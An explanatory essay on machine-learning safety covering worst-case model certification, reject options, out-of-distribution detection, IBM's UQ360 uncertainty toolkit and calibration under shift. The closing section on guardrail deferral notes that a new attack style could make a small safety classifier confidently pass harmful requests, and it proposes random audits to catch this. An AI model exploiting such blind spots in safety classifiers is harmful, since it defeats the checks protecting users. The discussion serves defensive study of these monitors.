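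The result also depends on which conditions the builder considers. If a drought would give A a risk of 13% and B a risk of 30%, when the best attainable is 10%, B's largest ratio becomes 3.0 and its largest difference 20 points, so A is better on both measures. A builder who never considered drought would choose the wrong model by this standard. But including every imaginable disaster might lead to a model that is mediocre everywhere. The formulas don't include a rule for choosing the conditions, which I think is their main weakness as a way to handle unknown conditions.

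Varshney and Alemzadeh apply a similar limit to fairness. They suggest that the risk of harm to a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. But their formula adds up the harm in each group without dividing by the group's size. If a lender wrongly refuses 20 of 100 protected applicants and 36 of 900 others, the ratio of the totals is 0.56, so the lender passes even though a protected applicant is five times as likely to be wrongly refused. Dividing each total by the group's size would make the formula match their stated aim.

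### Searching for the worst input

Wei and colleagues avoid the need to list distributions by looking for the worst single input. They compare a new model f with a reference model f₀ that experts already trust, and calculate

max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

D is the gap between the two predictions. C, the certification set, should contain every input the model might receive, however improbable, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

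Readable models make this search feasible. A decision tree gives the same prediction to everyone in the same leaf, so a computer comparing two trees only has to check pairs of leaves that overlap. For trees with eight and ten leaves, at most 80 comparisons cover every possible applicant. For collections of many trees, Wei and colleagues could calculate bounds on the gap, but they left a tailored method for neural networks to future work.

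The mortgage study compared the additive model with the eight-leaf tree, which served as the reference. The additive model's predicted chance of approval was furthest above the tree's for applicants whose debts exceeded 52% of income but who had requested preapproval. An expert might well prefer the tree's prediction there. In another group, the tree predicted a 65.2% chance of approval for everyone, while the additive model predicted much lower chances for people with low incomes and loans as large as the property's value. The additive model looks more sensible in this case. On a separate data set about income, the search found an odd dip in the additive model's score for people with capital losses between 1,598 and 1,759. Wei and colleagues suspect an artifact, since people who report such losses usually have high incomes.

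For the linear and additive mortgage models, the search also found larger gaps near the test cases than at them, so an ordinary test would have understated the disagreement. But a large gap doesn't show which model is wrong, and both models can make the same mistake even when the gap is small. The certification set may also include combinations of traits that no real person could have, which would exaggerate the worst case. The method is best seen as a way to find cases for an expert to examine, and the study didn't measure whether examining them prevents harm.

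### Declining to predict

In machine learning, safe fail takes the form of the reject option, in which a model makes no prediction and usually passes the case to a person. Builders often have the model reject cases close to the decision boundary, but that rule can miss a case unlike any in the training data.

An invented example shows why. A lender's model predicts repayment from income alone, and its training data covers incomes from 10,000 to 80,000. It puts the chance of repayment at 50% for an income of 30,000 and at 95% for 60,000. Many people in the data with incomes around 30,000 repaid and many defaulted, so the model's uncertainty there is based on evidence. For an income of 300,000, the model gives a chance indistinguishable from 100%. Nobody in the data earned close to that much, so the near-certainty comes entirely from the assumption that the model's curve keeps its shape at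 higher incomes. Such an applicant might be a fraudster. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features, however far they are from the decision boundary.

That requires a way to recognize a rare case, which is difficult with images. Kim, Tadesse and colleagues, including Varshney, tried to do this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021). They trained a neural network on skin images from a collection of 25,331, holding back two diseases, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions, to serve as unknowns. They used images from another collection, mostly taken with digital cameras and phones, to represent unfamiliar equipment. Their detector altered each image slightly, then checked the network's inner layers for unusual activity.

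Kim and colleagues scored detectors by how often they ranked an unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50. On the camera and phone pictures, their best version scored 91.0, compared with 74.4 for the network's ordinary confidence score. On the two unknown diseases, it scored 47.6 and 40.4, worse than guessing, while the ordinary confidence score reached 80.9 and 73.2. They suggest that altering the images blurred the features that distinguish one disease from another.

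A clinic doesn't know beforehand which kind of unfamiliar image will arrive, so it can't just pick the detector with the best score. The result also complicates Varshney's warning about confidence, since plain confidence was better at detecting new diseases. The camera and phone pictures covered 198 diseases, so that test mixed new equipment with new diseases. Most of the methods flagged dark skin as unfamiliar more readily than light skin, but the unknown-disease images included only 19 of dark skin, too few for a firm conclusion.

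More recent work suggests that unfamiliar diseases are a larger problem than differences in skin tone. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) reports that the balanced accuracy of a model trained on skin cancers fell from 0.62 to 0.21 on unfamiliar conditions. Differences between skin tones within the same disease were 0.10 to 0.18, with no consistent direction. When the model had first been trained broadly on dermatology, about ten labelled examples per category recovered most of the attainable performance. If that holds elsewhere, a clinic that can identify its new conditions may do better to collect a few examples and adapt the model than to rely on a detector. It would still need a detector, or an alert doctor, for diseases it didn't anticipate.

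Handing a case to a person also takes time. A doctor can look at a mole tomorrow, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in the two seconds its driver takes to react. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that human review is useless when decisions must be made in milliseconds, and that the only option then is to stop operations in a reasonable manner. Even stopping safely can be hard. A surgical team can switch to ordinary surgery, restart the robot or postpone the operation, but *On the Safety of Machine Learning* notes that robots with such fallbacks have still been involved in injuries to patients.

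### Safeguards outside the model

Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend procedural safeguards to catch problems that the design missed. These include software that warns inexperienced users when they set up training data or tests badly, and simulations of rare hazards such as a faulty sensor or a novice surgeon's wrong command. They also favour open source code, which outsiders can audit, and open data, because a model's behaviour depends as much on its data as on its code. Releasing data is easier for a government than for a company whose data are its main asset, and medical or loan records raise privacy problems.

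Documentation requires less of the supplier. In the XRDS article, Varshney describes the fact sheets that his IBM team had proposed, which he compares to food labels. A fact sheet states a system's intended use, the origin of its data and models, and the results of tests for accuracy, fairness and robustness to distribution shift. He expected companies to publish them voluntarily at first, with regulation and independent testing laboratories to follow. A fact sheet can report only the tests that someone ran, so a hospital with a new camera will learn little from a good robustness score unless the sheet also names the cameras used in the test.

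## What does UQ360 measure, and can its kind of estimate be relied on?

A system with a reject option needs a numerical estimate of its uncertainty to decide when to hand a case over. Uncertainty Quantification 360, or UQ360, is a free Python package for producing such estimates, testing them and presenting them to users. IBM announced it on 8 June 2021 (SiliconANGLE, 2021). Varshney is one of the seven IBM researchers who wrote the accompanying paper, *Uncertainty Quantification 360* (Ghosh, Liao and colleagues, 2021), and all seven are credited with equal contributions. They want to fix a common failure, in which a model makes a confident wrong prediction because the new data violate assumptions made during training.

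IBM's announcement, partly reprinted in Datanami's *IBM's Uncertainty Quantification 360 Toolkit Boosts Trust in AI* (2021), describes a nurse practitioner who uses a model to diagnose skin disease. The nurse accepts the model's diagnosis if its confidence is high and otherwise refers the patient to a dermatologist. In a second example, doctors would treat patients whom a model flags for sepsis with high confidence and order more tests for those whose predictions are uncertain. IBM warns that "patients may die" if the uncertainty estimates are unreliable.

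### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Ghosh and colleagues describe data uncertainty and model uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from problems in collecting data or representing the world, including mistakes in cleaning and labelling. Model uncertainty arises because a model simplifies the world. These roughly match aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, the terms used in VentureBeat's *IBM releases toolkit to help developers measure AI model uncertainty*. But a wrong label, which counts as data uncertainty, is epistemic by Varshney's definition because someone could correct it.

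The paper advises developers to improve how the data represent each case when data uncertainty is high, and to collect more data when model uncertainty is high. If a lender's applicants have identical files but different outcomes, collecting more files of the same kind won't help much, but recording recent job loss might. If the lender has hardly any files from farmers, it needs to collect more of those files.

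To estimate the two parts, a developer can use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over each of its internal weights instead of a single value. Each random draw of the weights gives a slightly different model with its own prediction. UQ360 includes a function that splits the uncertainty in these predictions using entropy, measured in bits. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p,

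H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the samples' own entropies, and the epistemic part is what remains. Here are three invented loan applicants, with two equally weighted samples for each:

| Chance of repayment in the two samples | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
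|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

A lender who saw only the average would treat the top two applicants alike. *JUCAL* (2026) compares samples that are all near the middle to several doctors who each say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis. If the samples were instead 0.05 and 0.95, the doctors would each be nearly sure but disagree, so more evidence might show which is right.

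The epistemic figure measures disagreement between samples, not how much information the model lacks. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) identifies incoherencies in these entropy measures and questions whether total uncertainty should be split into two parts that sum to it. I would treat 0.71 bits as a reason to look at the case, but I would not treat 0 bits as proof that the model has enough information.

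### Where the estimates come from

Ghosh and colleagues call a method intrinsic if it is designed to produce an uncertainty estimate along with each prediction. Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes are both intrinsic. A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution over all the curves that might fit the data. The plausible curves lie close together near the training examples and usually spread apart farther away. A Gaussian process could therefore give a high uncertainty estimate for an applicant with an income of 300,000 when nobody in the data earned more than 80,000. How quickly the curves spread depends on the builder's assumptions about their smoothness, so the estimate still relies on inductive bias.

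Quantile regression, also intrinsic, predicts a chosen percentile of the outcome. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 per unit of error when the prediction is too low and 0.1 per unit when it is too high. The average loss is lowest when nine outcomes in ten fall below the prediction. Predicting the 5th and 95th percentiles gives an interval that should contain 90% of outcomes.

Extrinsic methods add an uncertainty estimate to an existing model, which suits a hospital that has bought a model and can't retrain it. One method trains a second model, called a meta-model, on held-back examples to put an interval around the first model's predictions. Some meta-models predict the first model's accuracy on data without labels, which would help a lender who must wait three years to learn who defaulted. Recalibration corrects confidence figures that are systematically wrong. If predictions made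 at 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time on held-back examples, recalibration changes the 90% to 75%.

These extrinsic methods learn from examples the builder already has, so a meta-model trained on errors about city workers has no data on errors about farmers.

### Checking and presenting the estimates

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that prove right. To measure it, UQ360 can sort predictions into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

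ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a lender's model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 90 are right, so the calibration error is 0. After a distribution shift, the model makes another 100 predictions at 90% confidence and only 60 are right, so the error is 0.30. If the lender sends every case below 80% confidence to a person, that person sees none of these 200 cases, and the number of mistakes rises from 10 in the first 100 to 40 in the second.

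The calibration error is an average, so Varshney's objection to average error applies to it too. The 90 correct predictions before the shift might include all 50 about city workers but only 40 of the 50 about farmers. The overall calibration error would still be 0, although the model was overconfident about farmers. UQ360 has some tools for finding such problems. The documentation of CLIMB, a software project that includes a copy of UQ360's metrics, lists a plot of interval coverage across the range of a feature and a curve of how the error changes as the model rejects more cases. A developer can calculate the curve for separate subgroups.

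For numerical predictions, coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. A house-price model could get perfect coverage by giving every house an interval from zero to a billion dollars, so the toolkit also measures the intervals' average width. But sample code in the paper chooses between settings by highest coverage alone, which would favor intervals that wide.

UQ360 also offers several ways to present an estimate, with guidance based on research in psychology and human-computer interaction. These include a confidence score, a numerical range and a quantile dot plot, which might show 20 dots that each stand for a 5% chance. If three dots lie below the price a seller needs, the estimated chance of getting less is 15%. Ghosh and colleagues warn that even an accurate estimate can mislead people if it is poorly communicated. A clear plot of a wrong estimate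 could also mislead them. CSET adds that users need to understand when and why the estimates may be unreliable.

The package now looks dormant. *A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (Pintz, Sicking and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 toolkits and found that UQ360 had the widest range of methods but was less flexible than its main rivals, because it typically needed tabular data and many of its models had fixed designs or training procedures. The survey described it as actively maintained. In October 2026, however, the newest version on PyPI's *UQ360* page was 0.2, the third release, and the page listed support only for Python 3.7, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2023. Safety CLI's *Uq360* page dates the previous release to October 2021. IBM's *UQ360* code page still describes the library as "in development", but a hospital or lender would be unwise to build on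 it without checking that it works with current software.

### When the data change

The methods matter more than the package, since other software offers many of them. According to CSET's 2024 brief, good calibration is achievable in the laboratory, but nothing guarantees that it will last on data that differ meaningfully from the training data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that researchers long tested calibration mostly on familiar data. A large 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues was an important exception. It found that recalibration after training fell short under shift, while ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained models, held up better, according to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026). The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep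 learning* (2026) still calls calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of behaviour under shift.

Ensembles are among the best methods, but their estimates can be far off. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares four methods on small photographs with the most severe level of artificial corruption. The ensemble did best, yet it was right only 57.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.206. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 78%. It was much better at detecting that pictures of house numbers were unlike anything in its training data, scoring above 0.9 where guessing would score 0.5. An ensemble may therefore detect an unfamiliar kind of picture and still be overconfident about a damaged picture of something familiar.

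Recalibration did worse in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify satellite images. The researchers used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They chose the constant using clear images, then tested the model on images with heavy artificial cloud. For one model, the calibration error was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. Ensembles helped somewhat, and replacing the last stage of the model with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

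Intervals have the same problem. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) covers seven engineering data sets. One method, conformal prediction, sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-back examples, which mathematically guarantees coverage if new cases come from the same distribution. On familiar data, its intervals contained at least 94.6% of the true values in every data set. Bayesian networks and ensembles came close, averaging 96% and never falling below 92%. Coverage fell under a mild shift and fell sharply under a severe one, where no method that had to answer every case kept its target coverage.

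*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It tests models on tables of data, including Californian house prices. Under shift, total uncertainty rose, and for the ensembles and a related method most of the increase was epistemic, as it should be. But a single model with no epistemic estimate still had the best calibration on the Californian data, so an estimate can change in the right direction and still be too large or too small.

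One reason for these failures is that the samples or ensemble members can all give the same wrong answer, which CSET warns may create a false impression of confidence. In the bottom row of the table above, for example, both samples give 0.95, so the epistemic part is 0 whether or not the applicant repays. Similarly, several models trained on IBM's old resignation records could all have learned the temporary contract pattern, and they would then have agreed about employees to whom it no longer applied.

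Concept drift is even harder because it leaves the applicants' files looking the same. A fixed method that uses only the file will give the same file the same confidence as before, however good the method is. The lender has to learn about the drift from other sources, such as new repayment records or news about interest rates.

### Would a different mathematics help?

In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) argue that current methods fail because they represent ignorance with a single probability distribution. They say that Bayesian methods "average out" epistemic uncertainty by averaging over many possible models, that ensembles do the same and require a lot of computation, and that conformal prediction essentially models aleatoric uncertainty. They prefer models that output a set of probability distributions, called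 a credal set, which widens when the model has less evidence.

For the applicant with samples of 0.05 and 0.95, such a model could give a range from 0.05 to 0.95 instead of an average of 0.5, which would be more useful to a lender. But the entropy calculation already separates this applicant from the one with two samples of 0.5, so the Bayesian network loses the information only if its builder reports only the average. A range built from two samples of 0.95 would also have no width, so a credal set helps with distribution shift only if the learning method makes it wide for inputs unlike the training data.

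Manchingal and Cuzzolin cite experiments in which models of this kind did better than Bayesian networks and ensembles, including at detecting unfamiliar images. They also show two images from a collection designed to fool classifiers. A standard network mislabelled them with 86.9% and 94.95% confidence, while their model also mislabelled them, but with 32.93% and 3.96% confidence. Two images are weak evidence, since a model that is unsure about everything could also produce low figures. The experiments are better evidence, but Manchingal and Cuzzolin accept that nobody has shown the approach scales to the largest models.

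### Language models that guess

Confidence is harder to define for language models. CSET gives the example of asking for the capital of France, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same correct answer in different words. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 40% and splits the other 60% among longer sentences with the same meaning, 40% badly understates its confidence in the answer.

A simpler test is to take the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculate how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

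A low rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong answers, and it can come with many unanswered questions. A model that knows 80 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly on half of the rest gives 10 wrong answers. One that knows 40 and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest gives 6, but it leaves 54 questions unanswered. The rate also doesn't show why a model guesses. If training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or silence, guessing raises the expected score even at a 10% chance of being right, so a model with perfectly calibrated confidence would still learn to guess. If a wrong answer lost one point, the model would do better to stay silent whenever its chance of being right was below 50%.

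Researchers have had some success keeping language models calibrated on new questions. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), a model trained further on one set of science questions stayed well calibrated on three other sets of questions. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) presents a learned uncertainty score that transferred between data sets better than an earlier score. But switching between question sets is a much milder change than moving to the range of requests a public chatbot receives.

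### What Varshney's group does now

Varshney's group has since applied these methods to guardrails, models that check a language model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* is a 2026 workshop paper by Giandomenico Cornacchia, Varshney and eight others, including Prasanna Sattigeri, a co-author of the UQ360 paper. In its method, a small guardrail checks every input and passes the uncertain ones to a larger, more expensive guardrail. This is a reject option that usually defers to another model instead of a person.

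The team tested 18 guardrails on 10 sets of harmful and harmless examples. The guardrails included IBM's Granite Guardian, which Varshney helped to develop. Before correction, the guardrails' calibration errors ranged from 6% to 28%. Recalibration methods, including two from UQ360, brought the error below 2.5% in most cases. Two guardrails used together, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, came within one percentage point of the larger one's accuracy and cost 55% less to run than the larger one alone. If cost is proportional to size, the smaller model must have passed about 20% of inputs to the larger one.

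That is a good result for cost, but the pair can't be expected to be much more accurate than the larger guardrail alone. The saving also depends on the small model's confidence staying accurate when people send new kinds of input. *UniGuard* (2026) tests this on a different guardrail. The researchers set a confidence threshold at which the guardrail would decide at least 80% of cases in their development data by itself, then tried it on three other benchmarks. There the guardrail decided only about two-fifths of cases without calibration training and about three-quarters with it. In this test it handed over too many cases, which wastes money but is safer than handing over too few.

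A new style of attack could cause the more dangerous error, in which the small guardrail classifies a harmful request as harmless with high confidence and so doesn't pass it to the larger one. The operator could also send the larger guardrail a random 5% of the inputs that the small one classifies with high confidence. Under the same cost assumption, this would reduce the saving from 55% to about 51%, but it would give the operator some chance of discovering that the small model's confidence was no longer reliable.
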